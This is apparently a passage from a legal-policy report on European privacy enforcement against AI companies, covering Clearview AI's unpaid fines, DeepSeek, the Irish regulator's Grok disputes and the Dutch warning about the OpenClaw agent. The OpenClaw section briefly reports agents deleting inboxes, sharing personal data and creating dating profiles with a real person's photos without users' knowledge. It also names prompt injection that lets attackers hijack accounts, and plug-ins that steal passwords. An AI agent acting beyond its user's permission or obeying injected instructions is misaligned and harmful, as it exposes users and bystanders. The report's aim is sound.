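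Failing to appoint a representative is itself an infringement, subject to the lower of the GDPR's two maximum fines. The Dutch authority, the AP, found that Clearview had broken this duty, according to the EDPB's notice of the case. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) records that Austria's authority ordered the company to appoint a representative. A regulator can still bring a case against a company that has no representative, but even delivering the decision may be difficult. In April 2025, three years after Italy fined Clearview, a member of the Garante's board said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

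### Clearview's fines

Clearview's software searches the public internet for photos of faces and converts each face into a set of numbers describing its features. A customer uploads a photo of an unknown person, and the system returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. The database also holds associated information that helps identify people, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The database contained more than 30 billion photos at the time of the Dutch decision.

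The AP held that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting the photos and that the numerical descriptions were biometric data, which the GDPR specially protects. It also found that Clearview had not properly informed people and had ignored two requests from people who wanted to see their data. The Austrian regulator objected that people had published their photos for quite different purposes. It ordered Clearview to delete the data of the man who had complained, but did not announce a fine.

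Clearview had no EU establishment, so each country could bring its own case. The table draws on the regulators' own notices and, for the Italian and Greek figures, on *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, a page by Privacy International, a campaign group that has fought Clearview in several countries.

| Authority | Date of decision | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (Garante) | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
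| UK (ICO) | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Appeal over the ICO's jurisdiction reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026 |
| Greece (Hellenic authority) | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France (CNIL) | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France (CNIL) | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million for disobeying its order | Unpaid |
| Netherlands (AP) | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for disobeying its orders | Unpaid, and Clearview can no longer appeal |

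The EU penalties total €95.7 million, excluding the additional Dutch amount. Clearview had paid none of them by October 2025, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). By then, Clearview said it had collected more than 60 billion images, roughly double the number in the Dutch decision.

France tried hardest to increase the pressure. In December 2021, the CNIL ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it had. Clearview did not comply, so the CNIL fined it €20 million and repeated the order. Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine* reported that the new order gave Clearview two months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) notes that Clearview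 sent no proof of compliance, and the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million, or 52 days at the daily rate. Daily penalties put pressure on a company that expects to pay eventually, but Clearview had given no sign that it would.

Besides fining Clearview, the AP issued four orders to end the violations and treated the company's persistence after the earlier penalties as a sign of intent. It also warned Dutch companies that they could not use Clearview's service, according to ABC News' *Clearview AI fined $33.7 million by Dutch data protection watchdog*. Clearview never lodged an objection, so it lost its right to appeal.

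Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said of the original French decision that the company had no customers or premises in France and was not subject to EU privacy law, according to SecurityWeek. His argument leaves out monitoring, which can bring a company under that law even without customers or premises in the EU. Jack Mulcaire, Clearview's chief legal officer, called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", as Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over 'Illegal Database'* (2024) reported. His claim that the decision is unenforceable has held up much better than his claim that it is unlawful. The decision is final under Dutch law, but the AP still has to collect the fine from Clearview in New York.

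### The British ruling on jurisdiction

In Europe, Clearview appealed only in the UK, according to noyb. That appeal has produced the most detailed reasoning on whether European privacy law covers the company.

The ICO had fined Clearview and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it held. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, held that Clearview's work fell within the law's territorial scope but outside its material scope (the kinds of activity it covers). The ICO therefore had no jurisdiction, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*.

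The ICO appealed and largely won. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, decided on 6 October 2025, a three-judge panel of the Upper Tribunal first considered whether Clearview's work fell under the GDPR's exclusion for activities outside the scope of EU law. Clearview sells to foreign police and security agencies, and argued that regulating its service would interfere with the functions of foreign governments. The tribunal held that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control, and does not protect a private company merely because its customers are governments.

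The judges then defined monitoring broadly. They held that it can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing personal data for possible later use in profiling someone. No human has to be watching, and another organisation can do the profiling. The judges also read the words "related to" in Article 3 broadly, so a company can come under the law because its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, even if it does no monitoring itself.

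Under this reading, a foreign company whose agent gathers and sorts information about people in the UK could not avoid the GDPR by saying that no employee looked at the results. It might not be able to avoid it by saying that only its customers were interested in those people, either. But the ruling does not make every use of an agent monitoring, and a single search for someone's phone number probably would not count. The tribunal interpreted the EU and UK versions of the GDPR together, but EU courts are free to disagree with it.

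The ruling may not last in the UK either. The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and a three-day hearing opened in the Court of Appeal on 19 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, Clearview argues that it does not monitor people itself, that its processing does not relate to its customers' monitoring in the sense of Article 3, and that work for foreign states is outside the law in any case.

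The account of Clearview's position on the last point comes from an opponent, Privacy International, which is supporting the ICO in the case. The group replies that only governments can claim immunity and that Clearview does not claim any for its own activities. It also says the appeal must fail if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. The definition of monitoring is therefore the most important point in the case, and it could decide the company's future, since Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

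Even a complete win on appeal would not be enough for the ICO to collect its £7.5 million fine. The case would return to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified. If the ICO won there too, it would still have to collect the money from an American company, more than four years after issuing the fine.

### Why the EU fines remain unpaid

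A regulator can normally use its own country's courts and bailiffs to collect a fine from a local company, but it has no such power in New York. Solomon (2025), an investigative news outlet, cites a 2021 study for the EDPB warning that GDPR fines may be unenforceable abroad. The United States and many other countries do not treat foreign administrative penalties as binding. The study classed the fines as public law matters, which countries generally do not enforce for one another without a specific treaty.

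This obstacle remains even if everyone agrees that the GDPR applies. If Clearview accepted that it monitors people in France, the CNIL would have a stronger legal case, but seizing a bank account in Manhattan would be just as difficult. Conversely, a company with a large office in Paris could have plenty of assets within reach, but a court could still annul its fine, as the Rome court did with OpenAI's, because the wrong country's authority had issued it.

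Clearview is more careful where courts can compel it. In June 2024 it settled lawsuits from around the United States, combined in Illinois, over the same practice of collecting faces without permission. ABC News reported that lawyers estimated the deal could be worth more than $50 million. Clearview admitted no liability. The settlement suggests that the company's silence in Europe has more to do with the lack of consequences than with any inability to deal with a privacy claim, though it does not prove that Clearview would have paid European fines if it had assets there.

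When the AP announced its fine in September 2024, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable and fine them. According to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024), the French and Greek authorities had by then failed to collect their fines, and the AP was considering action against the managers in case it could not collect its own. No manager had been fined by October 2025, when noyb complained that the authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions.

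That month noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers, who could in theory go to prison. Article 84 of the GDPR allows member states to create penalties beyond the regulation's own fines, and Austria has made certain data protection violations a crime. In a criminal case, prosecutors would also have tools, unavailable to privacy regulators, for cooperating with other EU countries.

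The complaint was only a request to investigate, which the prosecutors could decline. Even a conviction would be hard to enforce against managers who stayed in the United States. Still, a manager might worry more about arrest at Vienna airport than about a fine on a company with no European bank account. Regulators could try the same approach against the makers of an agent, but they would need evidence that particular people had committed a crime under national law. That could be hard to prove if nobody had intended what the agent did.

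Authorities can also act against customers within their own country. The AP could enforce its warning to Dutch companies without Clearview's cooperation, because it can inspect and fine those companies directly. This could cut Clearview off from the Dutch market, but the company had little to lose because most of its customers are police forces elsewhere. Losing access to European users is a more serious threat to a company that wants them.

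### DeepSeek and the app stores

DeepSeek did have users in Europe. Its free chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the service, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, what personal data they collected, where it came from, what legal basis they had for using it and whether they stored it in China. They had 20 days to answer.

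Two days later the Garante announced an urgent order that immediately barred both companies from processing the data of users in Italy. It called their reply completely insufficient. The companies had said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante disagreed and opened an investigation.

DeepSeek's position was weak for the period when Italians could download the app, because Article 3 covers free services even if the company offering them has no office in Italy. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores around the time of the Garante's request. After that, the company could argue more plausibly that it no longer offered the service in Italy, since a website that Italians can still open is not in itself an offer. Leaving the market would not excuse what it had already done with its Italian users' data.

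Unlike the ChatGPT ban, the DeepSeek order led to no negotiated changes. An order can therefore protect people from a service without correcting it. The order does not protect data already on servers in China, which an Italian regulator cannot inspect.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to reach DeepSeek through the companies that distributed its app. Her office considered the GDPR applicable because DeepSeek offered the app in Germany with a German description and users could write to it in German. The office objected that DeepSeek sent users' data to China without showing that the data would be protected as well there as in the EU. On 6 May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to meet the legal conditions for such transfers, stop them, or withdraw the app from German stores, but DeepSeek did none of these.

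On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal material and requires the platform to consider the notice and decide on it. Apple and Google have subsidiaries, staff and large revenues in the EU, so they could not ignore a European regulator as easily as DeepSeek could.

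Kamp's notice was only a request, however, and left the decision to Apple and Google. A platform can lose its protection from liability if it keeps material it knows is illegal, but a notice establishes that knowledge only when the illegality is clear without a detailed legal examination. Whether Chinese law adequately protects a German user's data is hard to judge without one. In the months after the notice, neither Apple nor Google announced that it had removed the app, so Berlin's approach achieved less than the Italian order had.

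The European cases against DeepSeek have not reached a final decision. If the company opened an EU office, the escape route that Christakis and Monga describe, then under the Rome court's reasoning the unfinished cases would go to the authority in that country. DeepSeek would face fewer regulators, but the remaining one would have much more power over it, because it would have a local company to inspect and possibly assets to seize.

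App stores would give regulators a useful way to act against some agents, especially those that run on phones. They are much less useful when a business connects an agent to its own systems over the internet, or downloads a model and runs it itself. DeepSeek publishes many of its models for anyone to download. If a German company builds an agent on one of them and runs it entirely on its own machines, DeepSeek receives no data, and removing DeepSeek's app from the stores does not affect the agent. The regulator can still act against the German company.

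## Ireland's regulator, Grok and agents that read private messages

Most of the large companies that make AI agents have offices in the EU, which makes it easier for European regulators to act against them than against Clearview. Many of those offices are in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) probably has more influence over agents than any other privacy regulator in Europe. Since 2024 it has intervened four times over Grok, the AI model on Elon Musk's social network X. In late 2026 it persuaded several companies not to train their models on private messages that their agents could read. It obtained nearly all of these changes through negotiation or court action rather than fines.

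### How the lead-authority system works

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, a company's lead authority is the regulator in the country where the company has its main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides how and why the company processes personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on X because X's European headquarters is in Ireland, according to WTOP's *Irish privacy watchdog investigates Elon Musk's X's use of personal data* (2025). The DPC has also supervised AI from Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, among other companies, according to its own announcement (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Its list includes DeepSeek, although the company told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it.

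The lead authority deals with the company on behalf of the other regulators, but it does not take over cases against the company's customers. If a hotel chain in Madrid uses an agent from a developer in Dublin, the chain answers to Spain's AEPD for its use of the agent, and the developer answers to the DPC.

The lead authority can't decide a case alone. Suppose the DPC finds that a Dublin developer's agent sent customers' files to strangers, and it proposes a reprimand. Article 60 requires it to send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which are those in countries where the company has an office, where the processing substantially affects people, or where someone has complained. They have four weeks to object. An objection must address whether the company broke the law or whether the proposed measure is right, and must show that the draft would leave people at significant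 risk. Spain's authority might argue, for example, that a reprimand is too mild for a leak on this scale. If the DPC agrees, it revises the draft and the others get two more weeks to object. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.

If the DPC rejects Spain's objection, Article 65 sends the dispute to the EDPB, where the national authorities vote. The board has one month to reach a two-thirds majority, or two if the matter is complex. After that it has two weeks to decide by simple majority, and its chair breaks a tie. The DPC then has one month to adopt a final decision that follows the board's ruling. A serious disagreement can add more than four months to a case after the DPC has finished investigating it. The board can also settle disputes about which authority is competent, the question on which Italy lost its case against OpenAI.

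Article 66 provides a faster route. An authority that has taken temporary emergency measures in its own country can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision on permanent measures. The board must adopt that decision within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can also request such a decision when the lead authority has failed to act on an urgent problem. A three-month ban in Italy could thus become a lasting ban that the DPC has to impose, if the Garante persuaded a majority of the board.

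In urgent cases, Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 allows the DPC to ask the High Court to order a company to suspend, restrict or stop processing personal data. The DPC first used this power against X.

### Four disputes over Grok

Grok is a family of language models that powers a chatbot on X. From 7 May 2024, X used the public posts of its European users to train it. The DPC applied to the High Court on 8 August. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of the posts it had processed up to 1 August, as the DPC announced in *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, accepted that the matter was urgent. She said X seemed to agree that users needed extra protection, but had introduced it months after the training began, and not for everyone at once.

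On 4 September X made its undertaking permanent and the court closed the case, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024). The Journal reported that X had to delete the posts. The dispute took less than four weeks in court and ended without a ruling on whether X had broken the law, so other companies learned little about what they could do with their own users' posts. To address this, the DPC asked the EDPB for a general opinion on AI training, which the board issued that December.

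The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) describes the undertaking as a permanent commitment not to train Grok on EU users' data, but the DPC and The Journal say it covered only the posts from those twelve weeks. The narrower version fits better with the inquiry the DPC opened in April 2025 into whether X had lawfully used European users' public posts to train Grok. If X had promised never to do this, the DPC could have gone back to the High Court and complained of a broken undertaking instead.

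The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggests that the purchase of X by xAI, Musk's AI company, may have prompted the inquiry. The DPC last fined the company in 2020, when X was still Twitter. The fine was €450,000, and the case was the first that the EDPB settled under Article 65.

The third dispute was about sexualised images produced by Grok. In January 2026 users discovered that it would make them from ordinary photos of real people posted online. The people depicted included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. X introduced some restrictions, but PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* reported that these did not satisfy European authorities. The Data Protection Commission (2026) had been in contact with X for several weeks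 when it announced a "large-scale inquiry" on 17 February.

The DPC is examining whether X complied with four articles of the GDPR. Articles 5 and 6 cover the basic principles of data processing and its legal basis, and it is hard to see what legal basis X could have for turning a stranger's holiday photo into a sexualised image. Articles 25 and 35 are more relevant to agents. X will presumably point out that its users requested the images, but the DPC can still ask why X designed a product that granted such requests (Article 25) and whether X assessed the risk before release (Article 35). A developer whose agent does something harmful at a user's request would face the same two questions. The inquiry also covers the publication of the images on X as well as their creation, which makes Grok closer to an agent here than an ordinary chatbot is.

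The fourth dispute does involve an agent, X's Grok Bot. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing POLITICO, reported that the DPC had asked X to stop training models on information about third parties that Grok Bot had gathered. The DPC regarded the practice as a serious concern, and X confirmed that it had suspended it. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* also describes the stop as provisional. A suspension prevents further training but does not remove the information from any model X has already trained on it.

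Britain has a separate case because it left the EU and its lead-authority system. The ICO's formal investigation into Grok was still under way on 8 October 2026, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

| Case | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DPC court action, August 2024 | Training on public posts | Closed in September 2024 after a permanent undertaking |
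| DPC inquiry, April 2025 | Whether training on public posts was lawful | No decision announced |
| DPC inquiry, February 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | No decision announced |
| DPC request, November 2026 | Training on third parties' data gathered by Grok Bot | X has suspended this use |
| ICO investigation | The Grok chatbot | Still under way when last reported, in October |

### The December commitments

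Other companies besides X were interested in what their agents could collect. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, followed several weeks of talks with global technology companies that the DPC did not name. Several of them had planned to extract data from private messaging services through people's use of an agent or a similar tool and to train AI models on it. They have given the DPC "clear commitments" not to train on private communications.

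Private messages could easily end up in a model's training data. A user connects a mailbox so that the agent can find a flight confirmation or draft a reply. The agent reads some messages, which pass through the company's servers, and the company may keep a record of the exchange. If it then uses such records for training, its next model learns from the messages. Pinsent Masons warns that a model without suitable safeguards may later reveal personal data to other people in unexpected ways.

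The DPC asked the companies to stop, and also said that training on private communications seriously intrudes on the private lives of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. A court could reject this opinion, but it applies to every company, not only those that took part in the talks.

The people who write to an agent's user are in the weakest position. If a woman emails her brother about their father's depression, and the brother has connected an agent to his mailbox, only the brother has agreed to let the agent read her message. She probably has no idea that the agent exists. The most sensitive information in the email is about their father, who didn't write it.

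The brother's agreement cannot count as consent from his sister or their father. A company that wanted to train on the email might rely on legitimate interest, but it would struggle to show that its interest outweighed the rights of two people who could not have expected this use. Because the email concerns the father's health, the company would also need an exception under Article 9. The DPC reminds people that they can opt out of AI training and advises them to read the companies' policies. This advice is useful to the brother, but his sister would first have to find out which agent he uses, and do the same for everyone else she writes to.

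The use of sensitive data is less settled. The Data Protection Commission told the companies not to train on data about health and other specially protected subjects unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have promised not to use such data, but talks on this and other issues continue. The commitment on private communications should already cover a diagnosis mentioned in an email. The harder cases will probably involve agents connected to other services, such as a health app, where the sensitive data is not in a message.

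The DPC also states that the issues in its December statement are specific to training. The companies have not promised that their agents will read fewer messages, delete them sooner or ask before forwarding them. An agent could attach someone's medical note to a hotel booking without its developer breaking any of the commitments. In the example of the brother and sister, the agent may still read and summarise the email without the sister knowing.

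The commitments might reduce such failures indirectly, since a company that cannot train on its users' mail has less reason to collect it. But users want an agent that can find anything, and that demand is probably a stronger reason to give agents broad access. The DPC says it will keep assessing other data protection problems with agents alongside authorities in other countries.

### What the DPC's supervision involves

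The December talks fit the way the DPC usually handles AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's September report on its supervision work from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process that is separate from its formal inquiries. Companies discuss a product with the DPC before they start processing people's data, and the DPC tries to influence the design. The DPC calls this a quasi-regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, companies develop products under a regulator's supervision.

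In those five years the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services and read thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and other compliance documents. This work increased significantly over the period, partly because of generative AI. In *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, Linkomies reports that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's dealings with the companies it supervises, and that generative AI made up 79% of that share, or about a fifth of the total.

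Transparency problems came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Woollacott presumably uses "decisions" to mean recommendations. Some companies had reasons for saying little. For example, criminals might evade a fraud detection system if they knew how it worked. The DPC replied that companies must still inform people beforehand, even if they explain the processing afterwards. It also objected to privacy notices that people cannot find, or that companies attach to features hardly anyone uses.

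This standard is awkward to apply to agents. A company can tell its users in advance that an agent will read their mail, but it cannot easily tell the other people whose messages are in the mailbox. It may not know who they are until the agent has opened the messages, and by then the processing has begun. The GDPR relaxes the duty to inform people when a company gets their data from someone else and contacting them would take disproportionate effort. Developers of agents will probably rely on this exception, but the December statement suggests that the DPC would not accept it in every case.

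The DPC's other main concerns were the amount of data companies used, the protection of children, and companies' legal basis for training, particularly their use of legitimate interest. Most of its work on AI products ended in recommendations. The DPC says it is ready to intervene urgently if a company does not deal with a serious risk, and the Grok cases show how it can do so. It can go to the High Court under Section 134 or open a formal inquiry under Section 110 of the same Act, which may lead to a fine.

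The DPC's supervision team has already dealt with some agents, and Woollacott reports that the DPC expects more such cases. It generally advises companies to consult it early, before they make decisions that are hard to reverse. For an agent, those would include which accounts it can open, what it stores and whether the company reuses the records.

### Are negotiated commitments enough?

The best argument for negotiation is that it is faster than a formal inquiry. X suspended the disputed use of public posts on the day the DPC went to court, and the companies in the December statement gave up their plans after a few weeks of talks. By early December 2026, the DPC had spent about 20 months on its 2025 inquiry into Grok and more than nine months on the inquiry into sexualised images without announcing a decision in either. Any draft decision will still have to go through Article 60. Delay matters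 particularly for training, because a company cannot easily remove one person's email from a trained model.

The DPC would need to be far larger to hold a formal inquiry into every AI product. Its supervision team dealt with an average of 36 a year. In 2025 the DPC completed four large inquiries and imposed fines of more than €530.77 million, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. It also received 16,160 new cases from individuals that year, 45% more than in 2024, while the number it concluded rose by only 12%, to 11,734.

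The DPC also could not have fined or otherwise punished most of the companies in December, because they only planned to train on private messages and had not yet processed them for that purpose. It could have issued formal warnings that the plans were likely to break the law. X's position is different if, as POLITICO reported, it had already used the information from Grok Bot.

The weakest part of the DPC's approach is its secrecy. The DPC did not name the companies, publish their commitments or say how it would check them. A person choosing an agent cannot tell whether its developer promised not to train on private messages or never planned to train on them. Journalists and researchers who discover a company training on private messages cannot tell whether it has broken a promise. People can easily misunderstand even a commitment whose terms have been reported, as the confusion over X's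 2024 undertaking to a court shows.

A regulator can negotiate more openly. In October 2026 the ICO named ten AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that had changed or agreed to change how they handle personal data. Stan reports that the list even included DeepSeek. The changes included clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights, and the ICO said it was monitoring whether the companies delivered them. But the ICO had spent two years on this work, and the DPC might answer that companies disclose their plans sooner if they don't expect them to be made public. That argument is plausible for a first conversation about an unreleased product, but less convincing once the company has agreed to change the product and the DPC has announced the result.

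How the DPC can enforce a commitment depends on its form. If X broke its 2024 undertaking, the DPC could ask the High Court to treat this as contempt. If a company disobeys a formal order, the DPC can fine it for the disobedience alone. The December commitments appear to have neither kind of backing, so if a company broke one, the DPC would have to prove that the training itself infringed the GDPR, through a new inquiry with all the usual stages and possible objections.

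The DPC would start that inquiry with an advantage, though, because a company that had discussed the matter with the regulator and promised to stop could hardly deny being at least negligent. Even a company that took no part in the talks would now struggle to plead ignorance, because the DPC has publicly said that training on private communications breaks the law.

Formal decisions are not always more secure than commitments, because a company can appeal against them, as OpenAI did successfully in Rome. A company that gives a commitment has nothing to appeal against, but it may want to renegotiate if the law changes. The privacy group noyb said in October 2026 that the position agreed by EU member states on reforming the GDPR would create massive loopholes for AI. If the final version makes it easier to train on personal data, companies may argue that the DPC's objection no longer applies,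 and nobody outside the talks knows whether their commitments would still hold.

The DPC argues that involving a regulator early is the most effective way to get products that respect privacy. The December result supports this for plans that companies have not yet carried out, because people's messages stayed out of the training data and a fine could not have achieved more. The argument is weaker when a company has already acted. X has had four disputes with the DPC over Grok in a little over two years, and the permanent undertaking that ended the first did not prevent the others. Another negotiated pause is probably too little for a company with that record. The DPC could issue a binding order or a fine in either of its two open inquiries, and the Grok Bot case gives it grounds to consider a third inquiry.

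## The Dutch warning on OpenClaw and what guidance requires of agents

Ireland's DPC could negotiate over private messages because the companies it spoke to run their own agents and store the data. Regulators have no such company to negotiate with over OpenClaw, because people download the agent and run it on their own computers, where no authority supervises it. In February 2026 the Dutch authority, the AP, warned the public about OpenClaw. Around the same time, the Spanish and British authorities published documents on how organisations should design and control agents in general.

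### What OpenClaw can do

OpenClaw is free and open source, so anyone can read, copy and change its code. Peter Steinberger developed it, according to Goldman (2026). It came out in November 2025 and was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot, according to Krebs on Security (2026), a cybersecurity news site. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reported that its claimed user count was above three million by April 2026.

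OpenClaw runs on the user's machine but relies on a language model, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, to plan its work. The user gives it access to email, files and online accounts, and it can act without asking permission for each step. Khaleej Times reported that a security company had spotted a dozen potentially dangerous actions by such agents, including deleting an email inbox and sharing personal information.

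OpenClaw can also harm people who have never installed it. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes agents that created dating profiles and chatted on their users' behalf, sometimes without the users' knowledge. At least one profile used a real person's photos without permission. An AI wrote this summary for the OECD's incident database, so the details may be unreliable.

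### The AP's warning

The AP issued its warning on 12 February 2026 and called this type of agent a "Trojan Horse", a term it took from security specialists. According to PPC Land, the AP warned that about a fifth of OpenClaw's plug-ins, which give it new abilities, appeared to contain software for stealing passwords or cryptocurrency. It also warned that attackers could use prompt injection in a website, email or chat message to take over the user's Google, Facebook or Apple accounts. It said other flaws let attackers run commands remotely and take full control of the computer, and that users could unknowingly make their own data public by choosing the wrong settings.

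The AP rejected the common assumption that a program is safer on the user's own computer than on a company's servers. An agent that reads the user's email will also read email that an attacker sends, wherever the software runs.

The AP told people and organisations not to use OpenClaw or similar agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data, such as passwords, financial records, staff files or identity documents. It asked parents to check whether their children had installed one at home. It advised anyone who kept using such an agent to be careful with plug-ins, restrict the agent's access and replace any passwords or access keys that might have leaked.

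The AP addressed its warning to the general public. PPC Land calls it a "formal warning", but it differs from a warning under Article 58 of the GDPR, which an authority gives to a particular controller or processor about processing it plans to carry out. The AP imposed no fines or orders, and ignoring its advice is not in itself an infringement.

The advice could still help prove negligence in a later case, because a Dutch firm that connected OpenClaw to its staff files after 12 February would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen a leak.

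The AP also wanted European regulators to clarify that the AI Act covers agents like OpenClaw, so that they could keep unsafe ones off the market. The Dutch government responded in April in written answers to a member of parliament, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026). In them, State Secretary Aerdts repeated the AP's advice and urged people to be very reluctant to use experimental agents.

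According to Aerdts, the AI Act applies to agents in three ways. An agent must meet strict requirements if it works in a high-risk area, for example by assessing pupils or serving as a medical device. If an agent deals directly with people, for example by emailing them, its provider must make clear that they are dealing with an AI system. The developers of the most capable underlying models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A home user's agent that sorts private email probably falls outside the high-risk areas, so the strictest of these rules would not cover much of what worried the AP.

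### Running an agent at home

Under Article 2, the GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". Its introductory text gives private correspondence, address books and social networking as examples, provided they have no connection with professional or commercial activity. A woman who lets OpenClaw sort her private email therefore has no GDPR duties, even though her mailbox contains other people's data, and the AP can advise her but not fine her. PPC Land reports the AP's position that individual users remain responsible for complying with the GDPR, but this can be true only of those whose use goes beyond personal or household activity.

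The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the exemption narrowly in two cases under the directive that preceded the GDPR. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer wrote about her colleagues on a web page and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The court held that publishing personal data to an unlimited number of people on the internet is not a private activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man put up a security camera to protect his family's home, but it also filmed the public street, so he could not rely on the exemption.

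No machine chose what to publish in either case. *Lindqvist* suggests that the exemption no longer applies if a man asks his agent to find him a date and it posts a public profile with a stranger's photos. He would argue that looking for a date is a very personal activity. But he gave the agent the power to post in public, and the stranger's photos are just as public as if he had uploaded them himself. An authority would have good reason to treat him as a controller, though ordering him to take the profile down would help the stranger more than fining him.

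Mixed use will probably be a more common problem. A freelance translator may use one mailbox for clients and relatives, but the exemption covers only her messages with relatives. She is the controller for her clients' messages, so if she connects OpenClaw to the mailbox, she needs a legal basis and proper security for those messages, like any other business.

The exemption leaves a gap when everything stays within private life. If the woman's agent forwards a friend's message about his divorce to the wrong relative, the friend's private information has been disclosed, but there is no controller he can report to the authority. If he finds out, he might have a civil claim under national law.

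If the woman's agent sends the friend's message to a model on a company's servers, that company is not exempt and must handle the message lawfully and keep it secure. It is less likely to be responsible for the agent's choice of recipient if it only supplied the model. If she also runs the model on her own computer, no company receives the message. This is the most private arrangement, but the GDPR may not apply to anyone involved, so the friend can have the least protection when the agent makes a mistake.

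### Running an agent at work

The household exemption doesn't cover an employee who uses OpenClaw to answer customers. The employer is the controller and, under the *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment, is liable even if management never knew about the agent. If the employee takes customer data for his own purposes, such as a side business, he may become a controller himself, but the authority can still ask why the company's security let him connect the agent.

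The AEPD calls unofficial agents "BYOAgentic", short for "Build Your Own Agentic". The name is modelled on the older practice of bringing personal phones to work. Some tools are so easy to use that unqualified staff can build an agent in minutes, and its apparent success hides the risks. The AEPD considers adding an agent to a company's work to be a redesign of a business process, which managers, technical staff and, where appropriate, the data protection officer should carry out together.

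The ICO, the British regulator, shares the concern. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, it warns that improvised experiments by staff make it hard for a data protection officer to know what the organisation is doing with personal data, and it suggests setting clear limits on them. A written ban alone would probably not protect an employer whose computers let anyone install an agent and connect it to the customer database.

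### Publishing the code

A volunteer who writes and publishes part of OpenClaw receives no emails or files from its users. Someone who only publishes a tool is therefore normally neither a controller nor a processor. PPC Land argues that a platform with full system access and arbitrary plug-ins does not appear to meet the standard for data protection by design. That may well be true, but Article 25 of the GDPR places this duty on the controller that uses the software. The regulation's introductory text says only that producers should be encouraged to take data protection into account.

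The Lithuanian COVID-19 app case is unlikely to help an authority extend responsibility to the volunteers. The health centre in that case had a say in how the app would be used, whereas someone who publishes a general-purpose agent has no say in what its users do with it.

The position changes if the publishers also run a service that collects data, such as a website with user accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* mentions a misconfigured database that reportedly exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, codes that give software access to an account. The operator of such a database is processing personal data and must secure it. Someone who writes a plug-in that steals passwords is also processing data, but dealing with that person is a job for the police.

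The AP said that "innovation and open source do not discharge the obligation to limit risks in advance." For OpenClaw, that obligation falls almost entirely on the organisations that use it, because the GDPR does not cover the volunteers or most home users.

### The Spanish guidelines as engineering requirements

The AEPD's February guidelines give much more detail on how to build an agent. They do not cover domestic use and are not law, but a company that ignores them may struggle to show that it took suitable precautions. The table pairs the main measures with the GDPR duties they most directly help meet.

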